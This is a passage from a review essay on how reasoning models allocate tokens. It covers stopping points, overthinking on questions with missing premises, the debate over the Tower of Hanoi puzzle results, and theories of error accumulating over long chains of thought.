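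A better test is whether the price removes tokens where they contribute least. De Sabbata and colleagues divided their questions by whether the base model could answer them without reasoning. Compared with STaR, which has no token price, the price cut the smaller model's chains by 44% on easy questions and 26% on hard ones, as a sensible trade-off should. It cut the larger model's chains by 31% on both. With STaR, the larger model's chains were already 36% shorter on easy questions than on hard ones, and the price left that difference unchanged. A uniform tendency to write less explains the larger model's result just as well.

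The e1 models adapt to difficulty, but their reward sets a limit proportional to each problem's usual length rather than applying the same penalty per token everywhere. Kleinman and colleagues looked for the best effort setting when the penalty per token falls as the time students get per problem increases: about one minute for MATH500, three for AMC, a competition easier than AIME, and twelve for AIME. Roughly the same setting was best on all three, so at a given setting an extra token adds about a twelfth as much accuracy on AIME as on MATH500. A model facing the same penalty per token on both would shift effort from AIME to MATH500 until an extra token added the same accuracy on both.

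The result with the large fixed penalty is closer to what the theory predicts. At λ = 0.001 and one point per right answer, the penalty for a thousand tokens cancels the reward, so the best response is to keep traces very short and abandon many problems. But a harsh enough penalty would shorten traces under any of the explanations. Distinguishing them would require training copies of one model at several moderate penalties, with a loss that doesn't cancel the penalty on easy questions, and comparing the results with success curves measured beforehand. Bounded optimality predicts that even the lowest penalty eliminates the tokens spent on the flat end of the curve for easy questions. It also predicts that each further doubling of the penalty shortens the trace by a fixed number of tokens, larger for harder problems, until the problem is no longer worth attempting.

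## Whether a model stops at the right moment

A reasoning model may keep writing after it could have given the right answer. The extra tokens may only be wasted, or they may do harm by leading the model to abandon that answer. If the model's training reward doesn't depend on the number of tokens, only the harm counts against the model.

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, measured the harm directly. They define two probabilities at each point in a reasoning trace. The commitment, π, is the chance that the model's answer is right if it has to answer now. The verdict, Φ, is the chance that its final answer will be right if it continues until it finishes or reaches the token cap. Continuing raises expected accuracy when Φ is above π and lowers it when Φ is below π.

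### Why the verdict alone cannot say when to stop

Suppose two traces each have a 50% chance of ending in the right answer. If the model had to answer now, it would be right 75% of the time on the first trace and 25% of the time on the second. Stopping now would therefore raise accuracy by 25 percentage points on the first trace and lower it by 25 on the second. Even a perfect classifier trained to predict whether a trace will end in the right answer would give both traces the same 50% estimate.

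Watching the verdict over time doesn't help either, because a steady verdict is no evidence that further reasoning is harmless. An exact forecast has no predictable trend, since it already includes any decline that a forecaster could foresee. Suppose a coin toss at the very end decides whether the final answer is right. The verdict stays at 50% until the toss, whether the commitment has meanwhile risen to 75% or fallen to 25%.

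Once tokens have a price, the value of letting the model finish is

Φ − π − c·E[K]

where c is the token price and E[K] the expected number of tokens still to come. This is the value of computation for one very large step, the whole remainder of the trace. At the price of 0.01 per thousand tokens used in the worked example, the trace with a commitment of 25% is worth finishing if it needs fewer than 25 thousand more tokens. The trace with a commitment of 75% should stop even if tokens are free. Where commitment and verdict are equal, any positive price favours stopping.

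A negative value means that answering now is better than running to the end, but stopping somewhere in between could be better still. For example, if the next paragraph corrects the answer and the fifty after it only repeat the correction, the model should stop after one more paragraph.

### How often continuing loses a right answer

The main experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. The model wrote one trace of up to 4,096 tokens for each MATH500 problem. At checkpoints every 512 tokens, the researchers copied the trace, closed the copy's reasoning and made the model answer within 48 tokens, while the original trace continued. For every trace that had a right answer at some checkpoint by token 2,048, they went back to the first such checkpoint. This gave 379 points, chosen without looking at how the traces ended. From each point, the model wrote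 four new continuations.

The immediate answer was right at all 379 points, and 96.4% of the continuations ended with the right answer, so continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.2 to 5.2). All four continuations kept the right answer at 348 of the points. At least two of the four lost it at 13 points, including 3 where all four did.

The result depends heavily on choosing points without regard to how their traces ended. At the 12 points whose original traces had ended wrong, only 47.9% of fresh continuations kept the right answer, against 98.0% at the other points. Studying only the traces that ended wrong would therefore have greatly overstated how often further reasoning loses a right answer. Some of the early answers at those 12 points were also partly lucky, since 80% were right on average when the researchers sampled sixteen immediate answers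 at each point.

Models lose right answers more often on some problems than on others. Zhou, Rong and Lin ran eight fresh traces on each of the 367 harder MATH500 problems, and 3.4% of the traces had a right answer early and a wrong one at the end. Ten problems accounted for 40% of these cases.

The 3.6-point figure measures the harm from continuing only in cases where the model's answer is already right and can't be improved. A model in the middle of a trace isn't told whether its answer is right, and if the answer is wrong, continuing can only help. The overall value of continuing therefore depends on how often each case occurs.

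In a further test at 90 of the points, the researchers inserted a sentence into the reasoning that claimed an earlier error and supplied a wrong answer. Immediate answers were then right only 32.2% of the time, and 64.4% of them repeated the planted answer. Yet 93.6% of continuations still ended with the right answer, compared with 94.4% without the planted sentence. Continuing therefore raised accuracy by about 61 percentage points, because the rechecking that looks wasteful on an undisturbed trace corrected the planted error.

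### Why accuracy can fall with length when no answer gets worse

Researchers often plot accuracy against the number of tokens and find that it rises and then falls. The fall can appear even if no answer changes, so it doesn't prove that long reasoning does harm. For example, if four traces are still running at some budget and three of them currently have the right answer, accuracy among running traces is 75%. If two of those three then finish, one right and one wrong trace remain, and accuracy among running traces drops to 50%.

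Zhou, Rong and Lin separate the two effects with an exact identity. Between any two budgets,

change in accuracy among running traces = within-trace change + composition change

The within-trace change compares answers at the smaller and larger budgets, using only the traces still running at the larger one. The composition change is how much the average shifts because finished traces drop out of it.

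Their figures for the 1.5-billion-parameter model show this over a single interval. At 2,048 tokens, 270 traces were still running, and 153 of them (56.7%) had the right answer. Over the next 512 tokens, 48 traces finished, 46 of which had already been right. Of the 222 that kept going, 107 (48.2%) had been right at 2,048 tokens and 115 (51.8%) were right at 2,560. The plotted accuracy therefore fell by almost 5 points, from 56.7% to 51.8%, even though the traces that kept going had a net gain of eight right answers.

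From 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, the within-trace changes for this model add up to +8.5 points and the composition changes to −16.8. The same pattern held in other models:

| Model and token range | Change among running traces | Within traces | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B, 2,048–4,096 | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B, 2,048–4,096 | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B, 2,048–4,096 | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
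| Phi-4-mini 3.8B, 2,048–4,096 | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, 2,048–4,096 | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B, 4,096–16,384 | −28.6 | +7.9 | −36.5 |

The last row is the least certain, because the interval for its within-trace change runs from −4.4 to +21.8. Long traces may therefore do slight harm at large budgets, but far less than the 28.6 points the plotted curve suggests.

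A similar distortion affects plots that sort finished traces by their natural length, without forcing answers along the way. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell by 9.1 points for every 512 tokens of length. Leaving out traces that hit the cap reduced the slope to 2.4 points. Comparing only problems of the same official difficulty level removed less than a tenth of the decline, so those levels are a poor guide to which problems are hard for this model.

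### Which earlier reports survive

The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lists five papers from 2025 that report accuracy rising and then falling with length. The decomposition undercuts any such curve that compares different sets of traces at short and long lengths. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding from AIME 2025 about problems that a model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. On 72% of them, the longer response was more likely to be wrong. Easy problems finishing first can't explain this, because each comparison is within a single problem. But a wrong turn early in a trace can make the trace long, so the finding doesn't show that stopping sooner would have produced a correct answer.

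Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, avoided the composition problem by testing the same 60 AIME problems at every token budget. If either of their two 32-billion-parameter models started to finish early, they appended "Wait" to keep it going, and when the budget ran out they forced an answer. In one case the model had the right answer, 220, at 4,000 tokens, then wrote that it might have overcounted, and by 8,000 tokens had changed the answer to 198. The DeepSeek model's accuracy rose from 37.8% at 2,000 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell slightly to 54.9% at 16,000.

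That last drop of 0.9 points is about half a problem, which does not fit the design the paper describes. With one deterministic answer to each of 60 problems, accuracy should move in steps of 1.7 points. The same model's result on GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, is easier to accept. Its accuracy fell from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000, or by about five questions. Even so, an experiment that prevents a model from stopping can't show that the model's own stopping point was a bad one, only what happens after it. Zhou, Ling and colleagues also report falling accuracy among traces that grew long naturally, but that comparison is between different traces and is open to the composition objection.

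The truncation experiments of Guan and colleagues are harder to dismiss. They followed each trace to its natural end in models of up to 32 billion parameters. On average, accuracy at the end was 9.0 points below the highest accuracy measured on the same trace. The gap was only 1.8 points on MATH500, but 12.4 on programming problems and 17.0 on GPQA. These gaps cannot result from finished traces dropping out or from forced continuation.

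Picking the best of many noisy measurements can make accuracy seem to fall when it hasn't changed. Suppose accuracy stays at 60% throughout a trace and the experimenter samples sixteen answers at each of twenty points. The best of the twenty will show about 82% on average, an apparent loss of 22 points. This error can be larger on GPQA, where many answers are uncertain, than on MATH500, where answers are mostly right throughout. When Guan and colleagues recalculated the average gap with 4, 8, 12 and 16 answers per point, they got 11.07, 9.87, 9.34 and 9.03 points. Plotted against the inverse square root of the number of answers, these values fall close to a straight line, which gives a gap of about 7 points when extended to an unlimited number of answers.

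A stopping rule could not gain even those 7 points, because the experimenter finds the best point in hindsight. Suppose a trace's commitment starts at 50%, moves to 75% or 25% with equal chances, and then settles at 100% or 0%. A trace at 75% ends right three times in four, and a trace at 25% ends right one time in four. Average accuracy is 78% at the best point of each trace and 50% at the end. Yet no rule without foresight can do better than 50%, because stopping at any point gives the same expected accuracy as continuing. The experiment therefore leaves open how much harm continued reasoning does in science and programming. Zhou, Rong and Lin measured that harm directly, but only in mathematics and in models of up to 8 billion parameters.

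### What a perfect stopping rule would gain

An oracle, an imaginary stopping rule that knows the right answer, gives an upper limit on the gain from stopping earlier. Zhou, Rong and Lin's oracle ends each trace at the first checkpoint where the model would answer correctly, and lets the trace run if there is none. On traces set aside for testing, it raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 77.3% to 79.1% and cut the average trace from 2,808 tokens to 1,713. It raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 77.5% to 80.0%. It cut token use by 39% for both models.

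The gains in accuracy come from only two of 110 traces for the smaller model and two of 80 for the larger. A better estimate for the smaller model uses all 367 of its traces on the harder problems. Thirteen of them had the right answer at some checkpoint but ended with a wrong one, which puts the oracle's gain at 3.5 percentage points.

Stopping rules without access to the correct answer did much worse. Zhou, Rong and Lin replayed 44 versions of practical rules on the smaller model's traces, and none improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. One natural rule stops when the model gives the same answer at two successive checkpoints. It reduced the average to 1,625 tokens but lowered accuracy to 65.5%, because a model can repeat a wrong answer as easily as a right one. That trade-off is worthwhile only if the penalty per thousand tokens is above 0.10, ten times the penalty in the worked example.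 The replay is unfair to some published methods because it checked whether to stop only every 512 tokens. Two methods designed for more frequent checks never stopped a trace at their original settings.

Guan and colleagues compared oracles that make different kinds of decisions, across six models and four groups of problems. An oracle that can only choose between full reasoning and none for each question needs 71% of the usual token budget to match full accuracy. One that sets a separate cap for each question needs 35%, and one that picks an exit for each trace needs 14%. The 14% figure benefits from the same lucky maxima as the gap in accuracy. The 35% figure is more reliable because each cap applies to sixteen traces, so the luck partly averages out. The oracle that sets caps also corresponds to the thinker in the worked example. Guan and colleagues tested one practical method for each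 kind of decision, and all three fell short of the matching oracle.

### Confidence thresholds and an explicit token price

Early-exit methods end a reasoning trace before the model would. Many of them stop once a classifier is confident enough that the current answer is right, without considering whether further reasoning is likely to help. In *OS-Pruner*, Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026) prove that such a rule can do worse than the best rule by an arbitrarily large factor, even with a perfect classifier and the best available threshold.

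Their proof needs only two kinds of trace, equally common. Suppose that the current answer has a 5% chance of being right in both. On a promising trace, another ten thousand tokens will certainly produce the right answer. On a hopeless trace, another eighty thousand will end in a wrong one, with no chance to stop on the way. At 0.01 per thousand tokens, the best rule continues the promising traces and stops the hopeless ones, for an average value of

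½ × (1 − 0.10) + ½ × 0.05 = 0.475

A threshold rule has to treat both kinds of trace alike, because both show 5%. If it always stops, it earns 0.05. If it always continues, it earns ½ × 0.90 − ½ × 0.80, which is also 0.05. The best rule earns 9.5 times as much, and lowering the 5% while lengthening the hopeless traces can make that ratio arbitrarily large. The construction is extreme, so it proves that threshold rules can fail badly but doesn't show how badly they fail in practice.

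OS-Pruner itself is a small addition to a reasoning model. After each paragraph it gives a probability of stopping, and training adjusts that probability to maximise accuracy minus a price per token. It learns to stop when the answer available now is worth at least as much as another paragraph followed by the best decision after that, so it allows for the option of continuing briefly. Ehab and colleagues tested it on models whose own reasoning they left unchanged. The last column of the table gives the token price above which stopping early pays for the accuracy it loses:

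| Model and problems | Tokens, full and pruned | Accuracy, full and pruned | Break-even price per thousand tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B, GSM8K | 1,219 and 496 | 88.7% and 88.0% | 0.010 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B, MATH500 | 3,377 and 1,325 | 77.4% and 78.1% | none needed |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B, AIME | 9,873 and 9,190 | 48.0% and 47.1% | 0.013 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, GSM8K | 278 and 223 | 93.4% and 92.7% | 0.13 |
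| GPT-OSS-20B, MATH500 | 1,126 and 728 | 92.3% and 89.4% | 0.07 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME | 6,001 and 5,617 | 67.5% and 66.0% | 0.04 |

The Qwen model's starting accuracy on MATH500 is suspiciously low, which makes it doubtful that the model could skip 61% of its reasoning without losing accuracy. Guan and colleagues measured 93.1% for the same model when it wrote its final answer normally. Ehab and colleagues made it give a bare answer as soon as the reasoning ended, and they found that it often leaves part of the working for the answer section. When they let it write freely there, it compensated for stopping early by reasoning in the answer, which used some of the tokens saved. GPT-OSS-20B followed the instruction to give only an answer, so its rows are more trustworthy. They show that it stops much closer to the right moment. At 0.01 per thousand tokens, none of its three early exits is worthwhile.

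### Whether models hold the information needed to stop

Huang and colleagues argue that models stop late because they don't use the information they have about whether their answer is right, rather than because they lack it. Their search method extends several versions of a reasoning trace in parallel, token by token, and keeps those with the highest average log-probability over the whole text so far. It accepts the first version that produces the end-of-reasoning marker. On 100 MATH500 problems, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model got 92% right with this method, using 2,213 tokens of reasoning, compared with 84% and 3,126 tokens with ordinary sampling. When the method chose which versions to keep by the probability of their latest token alone, accuracy fell to 79%.

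In the successful version of the search, the end marker was usually the most probable next token when it appeared. The researchers conclude that the model implicitly knows when to stop and that ordinary sampling hides this. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that the model gives high probability to some short, accurate traces, which a search can find. It doesn't show that a model partway through an ordinary, longer trace could detect the right point to stop. The 2,213-token figure also excludes the versions that the search generates and discards. Part of the accuracy gain may come from a weak baseline, because the ordinary sampling used a high-randomness setting. With less randomness, Guan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 93.1% on the full problem set.

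More direct evidence comes from a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally at each token. Hu and colleagues cite work which found that these states carry signals of whether an answer is correct, and that models use those signals poorly when deciding to stop. OS-Pruner reads the same hidden states, and on GSM8K it removed 59% of the Qwen model's tokens while lowering accuracy by 0.7 points. But the signals are far from complete. When Zhou, Rong and Lin trained simple classifiers on hidden states to predict whether a trace would end in a correct answer, the classifiers ranked a successful trace above an unsuccessful one only about three times in four. Some of the oracle's 39% saving is therefore impossible for any program limited to this information, and under bounded optimality that part doesn't count against the model.

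### Lost accuracy or wasted tokens

For small models on mathematics, the departure from optimal stopping is mostly wasted tokens. Judged by the training reward, which doesn't penalize token use, these models stop nearly as well as they could, because they lose only the few right answers they abandon, and even an oracle would recover no more than about 2 to 4 points. The wasted tokens also count as a loss for a user who wants to limit token use. If that user values a thousand tokens at 1 point of accuracy, the 1,095 tokens that the oracle saved on each problem are worth 1.1 points. At 10 points per thousand, they are worth 11 points, far more than the abandoned answers.

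Continued reasoning may reduce larger models' accuracy more in science and programming, since Guan and colleagues found their widest gaps there. Settling this would require repeating the 379-point experiment on GPQA with a model of at least 32 billion parameters. The experimenters would find the first right answer in each trace without looking at how the trace ends, run fresh continuations from that point, and count how many don't end with the right answer.

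## Hard problems and problems with no answer

The worked example also predicts that effort will rise with difficulty and then fall once success is too unlikely to justify the tokens. To look for that fall, researchers need problems whose difficulty they can raise in small steps until the model fails.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles of adjustable size:

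| Puzzle | Task | Moves in the shortest solution | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks to another peg one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^N − 1 | 7 to 9 disks |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers along a line with one gap | (N + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry N actors and their N agents across, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | Roughly proportional to N | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
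| Blocks World | Merge two stacks of blocks into one in a given order | Roughly proportional to N | Between 4 and 30 blocks for R1 |

The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, R1, a smaller model distilled from R1, and o3-mini at two effort settings. Each made 25 attempts at every puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. Reasoning grew longer as the puzzles got larger until accuracy approached zero, then got shorter, although the models were mostly far below their token limits. The drop was steepest in o3-mini and milder in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues plot the token counts without stating them, so the size of the drop is hard to quantify, but the curve has the shape the theory predicts.

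### The dispute over the puzzles

Within days, Lawsen (2025) objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that practical limits had been mistaken for failures of reasoning. The Tower of Hanoi needs 1,023 moves for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for twelve or thirteen disks at most. Models sometimes wrote that they would stop listing moves to keep the answer from getting too long. River Crossing had a worse flaw. Its boat held three people, which makes the puzzle unsolvable for six or more pairs, yet every attempt at these versions counted as a failure.

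Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the fifteen-disk puzzle. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

In a revision of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Tower of Hanoi above twelve disks and River Crossing above five pairs. Neither change removes the main finding. The models already failed at River Crossing with three pairs, and Lawsen concedes that most of them collapsed on the Tower of Hanoi before nine disks, well short of the token limit. On eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. Putting the full algorithm in the prompt did not help. Together with Lawsen's programs, these results suggest that the models had the right method but could not carry out hundreds of steps without an error.

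In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so no answer had to be long, but the model still failed from about eight disks. Tokens per request rose with the number of disks, then dropped at the sizes the model could not solve. They think the drop means the model recognised a hopeless task. But each attempt ended at the first mistake, so the averages for large puzzles come mostly from opening requests. If those take fewer tokens than later ones, the average would fall even if the model wasn't giving up.

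When two copies of the model took turns at the same puzzle, token use stayed high at every puzzle size. The copies often kept moving disks back and forth, legally but without progress. Changing the format was therefore enough to make the model persist instead of giving up.

On solvable versions of River Crossing, the model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four. It did worst, and used the most tokens, with five pairs and a boat for three, a version with very few solutions. A sensible thinker might well persist on this version but not on the Tower of Hanoi, because a crossing plan is short and easy to check, whereas writing out a long list of disk moves takes many tokens even if the thinker knows the method.

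All these models date from early 2025, so the thresholds are weak evidence of what current models can solve. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reran the Tower of Hanoi with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models, but only up to eight disks, which is too few to show how effort changes beyond the collapse.

### Giving up or breaking down

R1's results on the Tower of Hanoi allow a rough check of whether giving up would have been sensible. R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. If every move has the same independent chance of being right, the eight-disk result implies a chance of about 99.3% per move. At that rate, R1 would solve nine disks 3.3% of the time and ten disks 0.1%. A small, steady error rate can therefore produce a sudden collapse, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves and so roughly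 squares the chance of success.

At the worked example's penalty of 0.01 per thousand tokens, writing out the moves incurs a total penalty of about 0.026 for eight disks and 0.051 for nine. The chance of success is 0.182 at eight disks and 0.033 at nine, so the attempt is worth making at eight but not at nine. If only the answer's tokens are counted, the same holds for any penalty between about 0.006 and 0.07 per thousand tokens. A thinker with a penalty in this range should therefore stop trying at about the size where R1's accuracy vanished.

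This doesn't show that R1 made any such calculation, and there are reasons to doubt it. If training didn't penalize token use, the model gained nothing by giving up. A model that gives up sensibly should also skip the answer, or say that it can't solve the puzzle, instead of writing out a long list of wrong moves. Shojaee and colleagues analysed only responses that listed moves in the requested format, so they may have excluded responses in which the model said it was giving up. Their findings on Claude 3.7 Sonnet also look more like a failure of reasoning than a decision to stop. When it failed, it often settled on an early wrong answer and spent the rest of its trace on it.

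The size of the reduction matters too. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) finds that a model answers a given question correctly only when its reasoning exceeds a certain number of tokens. A thinker facing such a threshold should use enough tokens to cross it or almost none. Cutting the trace by a third or a half is the worst choice, because the thinker still does at least half the work and gets none of the benefit. A gradual decline makes sense only if the thinker is unsure where the threshold lies.

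Models may also have learned from text that people don't write out a thousand nearly identical moves. If so, they would write shorter traces on large puzzles regardless of their chance of success.

Three kinds of data would help separate these explanations. An experimenter could make the model continue after it stops on a nine-disk puzzle and measure how often the extra tokens lead to a solution. If they rarely do, the model lost little by stopping. The experimenter could also raise the reward for a solution, which should make the model give up only at larger puzzles, unless it is following a habit. The third kind of data is the model's estimate of its chance of success, which the experimenter would ask for before it starts. Giving up is sensible only if this estimate is low where effort falls, and roughly accurate.

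### Dropping an approach too early

A model can also underthink by dropping a promising approach too early while still working on the problem. In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for this in R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview on hard mathematics and graduate-level science.

To count the switches, the researchers first read QwQ's responses and collected phrases that mark a change of approach, such as "alternatively". They then used Llama-3.3-70B, a conventional language model, to find such phrases in each response and classify each one as a real change or only stylistic. They counted the passages between real changes as separate thoughts. On the AIME 2024 problems, wrong answers contained 225% more tokens and 418% more switches than right ones.

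Difficulty confounds these figures, because hard problems produce both more wrong answers and more changes of approach. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) controls for difficulty by comparing answers to the same question. On mathematics, the shortest of several traces was right 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points more often than a random one. But failure may cause the switching, because a model can stop once it finds the solution and otherwise has to try something else.

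A thinker should switch approaches when a new one offers a better chance of success per token, counting the tokens needed to set it up. Suppose that half of all approaches are sound and the thinker can't tell which. A sound approach produces the answer after 1,000 tokens on average, with a constant chance per token, and an unsound one never does. The longer an approach goes without an answer, the more likely it is to be unsound. If a new approach takes 500 tokens to set up, the thinker uses the fewest tokens per solved problem by dropping each approach after about 1,150 tokens of work. If setup takes only 50 tokens, it should switch after about 420.

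QwQ's switching words came 360 to 460 tokens apart on average, and R1's came about 580 tokens apart on AIME 2024. Those intervals could be too short or about right, depending on how much work it takes to start again.

Wang and colleagues therefore tried to find out whether the abandoned thoughts were promising. They gave each thought, along with the right answer, to two models distilled from R1, which rated whether the thought could lead to that answer. A thought passed if either model gave full confidence that it could. More than 70% of wrong responses contained at least one thought that passed.

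That share is much less impressive given the judges' errors. When tested on thoughts of known quality, they passed 10 of 55 bad ones (18%). At that rate, if the errors are independent, a response with six bad thoughts has a 70% chance of getting at least one passed. One QwQ response printed in the paper has 25 thoughts. The judges also knew the right answer, whereas the model didn't and could have had good reasons to drop an approach that turned out to be right.

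The proposed remedy gives better evidence because it changes the switching itself. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Wang and colleagues subtract 3 from the logits of switching words such as "alternatively" during the first 600 tokens of each thought. This divides the odds of those words by about 20 and needs no further training. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 38.3% to 44.1% for QwQ, from 61.4% to 64.1% for a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, and from 73.8% to 74.8% for R1. QwQ also gained 0.6 percentage points on the hardest MATH500 problems and 1.5 on science questions.

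Accuracy rose in all five comparisons, so these models probably did switch somewhat too early, and higher accuracy is an improvement even under a reward that ignores tokens. The evidence for R1 is thin because it gained only one point on a set of thirty problems, even though its switching words fell from 13.8 to 5.7 per response. Most of its switches were apparently harmless. To show that a particular switch came too early, an experimenter would have to restart the model many times from that point, make it stay with the old approach in half of the runs, and compare the success rates and token use of the two halves.

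### Questions with a missing premise

More reasoning can't answer a question that leaves out essential information. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed one number from each of 582 GSM8K word problems and one condition from each of 58 MATH500 problems. They also paired 300 elementary stories with unrelated questions and wrote 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as ln(a + b). The right response is to say that the question can't be answered or to ask for the missing information.

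On the GSM8K problems, the reasoning models wrote far more when the number was missing:

| Model | Tokens, complete question | Tokens, number missing | Ratio | Declined to answer or asked for the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 2.4 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 3.9 | 23.7% |
| R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 2.6 | 16.5% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 519 | 2,302 | 4.4 | 24.6% |
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 1.0 | 46.9% |
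| Qwen2.5-32B | 246 | 219 | 0.9 | 44.0% |

The last two models, which have no reasoning training, wrote responses of about their usual length and pointed out the missing information nearly half the time. Only o1 did so more often. When asked for the value of *a* with no other information, R1 wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2.

A longer trace on an unanswerable question isn't necessarily a mistake. Anyone who searches until they find something will search longer when there is nothing to find. How long to keep searching depends on how likely an answer is to exist. Suppose an answerable question takes 1,000 tokens on average, a right answer scores 1, declining scores 0, and each thousand tokens again subtracts 0.01. A thinker who starts out 99% sure that an answer exists should give up after 9,200 tokens. One who starts at 50% should give up after 4,600, and one who starts at 5% after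 1,700.

The models' beliefs about the question therefore matter. To look for signs of them, Fan and colleagues split each trace into steps at the blank lines and had GPT-4o judge whether each step expressed doubt that the question could be solved. R1 expressed such doubt in 95.5% of its traces on the GSM8K problems with a missing number. The traces averaged 54 steps, and the doubt appeared on average at the second. R1 also expressed doubt in every trace on the undefined formulas, but declined to answer only 6% of them.

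Models evidently notice early that a question is missing information, though this is a passing doubt rather than a conclusion. The published rates of such doubts cover only incomplete questions. If R1 voices the same doubt on many complete questions, the doubt is weak evidence that anything is missing, and R1 would be right not to stop at once. Even so, it is hard to justify fifty more steps of rereading the question and guessing what the user meant. Fan and colleagues found that these steps resembled one another more than the steps on complete questions did.

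The researchers blame training that doesn't limit response length, and suggest that other models then pick up the habit through imitation. In a small experiment that supports the second claim, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 50 of R1's responses to the undefined formulas. The model then gave longer answers to GSM8K questions, especially when a number was missing, and declined to answer less often. The fine-tuning used no reward, so a model can acquire this persistence by imitation alone.

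Training on answerable questions is another reason models persist on problems with no answer. If every training question has an answer and the reward is 1 for matching it, a model that declines always gets 0, so guessing is never worse than declining. Persisting is then a good policy in training, but it serves users poorly when they forget to include a number needed to solve the problem.

### Why longer traces can be worse

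The token price is not the only possible reason for a best trace length. Each step of reasoning can also introduce an error. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, built a theory on this, using long sums as their example. Splitting a sum into more steps makes each step easier, but it also gives the model more opportunities to go wrong. With N steps, the chance of a right final answer is

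A(N) = α·[(1 − E)(1 − σ)]^N

where σ is the chance of picking the wrong sub-problem at a step, E is the chance of getting the sub-problem wrong, and α is a constant. In the simplest version, E = T/(NM), where T is the number of additions in the problem and M measures how many the model can manage in one step.

With α = 1, T = M and σ = 1%, accuracy is 24% with two steps, 32% with eight and 26% with thirty-two. If T doubles and σ stays the same, the best number of steps doubles to about sixteen, and accuracy at that length drops to 10%. A more capable model, with a larger M, needs fewer steps.

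Experiments are consistent with both tendencies. On hard MATH500-style competition problems, the reasoning length with the highest accuracy fell from 14 steps for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to 4 for one with 72 billion parameters. For the small model, this length was greater on harder questions. *Critical Thinking* (2025) also reports that accuracy peaks at a certain length across a variety of models and tasks. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026) reach a similar result in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* by treating a task as a choice among many possible answers and reasoning as a series of smaller choices. They find that splitting the task helps only above a critical number of options per choice, and then only up to a certain depth.

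Wu and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning leads a model to the best solution length without a penalty for using tokens. They trained a small model on sums with 24 additions, worked out in 5, 6, 8, 12 or 24 steps, and then rewarded only correct answers. The model moved towards 5-step solutions, which were 96% accurate, compared with 68% for 24-step solutions. Bounded optimality for the training objective predicts this shift. However, 5 steps was also the shortest length available, so a preference for short solutions would have produced the same result.

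Error accumulation alone doesn't explain why a model would write less on the hardest problems. With σ constant, the best number of steps keeps growing as the problem gets harder, however small the chance of success. It falls on the hardest problems once each step carries a penalty. If the penalty is 0.001 per step, the worked example's penalty for a hundred tokens, the problem with T = 2M is still worth attempting. With T = 4M, the best accuracy is about 1% and reaching it takes some thirty steps, for a total penalty of 0.03, so the thinker should not start.

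Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, propose a different source of error. In the simple version of Wu and colleagues' theory, a step's difficulty determines its error rate, and its place in the trace makes no difference. Guo and colleagues argue that later steps are less reliable because a model finds it harder to retrieve the current state from a growing text. Their error rate at step d is

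ε(d) = ε₀ + γ·d/L

where ε₀ is the basic error rate, γ sets how fast it grows, and L is the number of steps over which the model can keep track of its own earlier work. The chance of m steps without an error is then at most

exp[−m·ε₀ − γ·m(m + 1)/(2L)]

With the values fitted to GPT-4o, ε₀ = 0.02 and γ/L = 0.001, the predicted accuracy drops to 50% at about 22 steps, compared with about 35 for a constant error rate of 2%. This 50% point, called the deterministic horizon, lay between 19 and 31 moves for twelve models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, on puzzles that require sorting a list by swapping neighbours.

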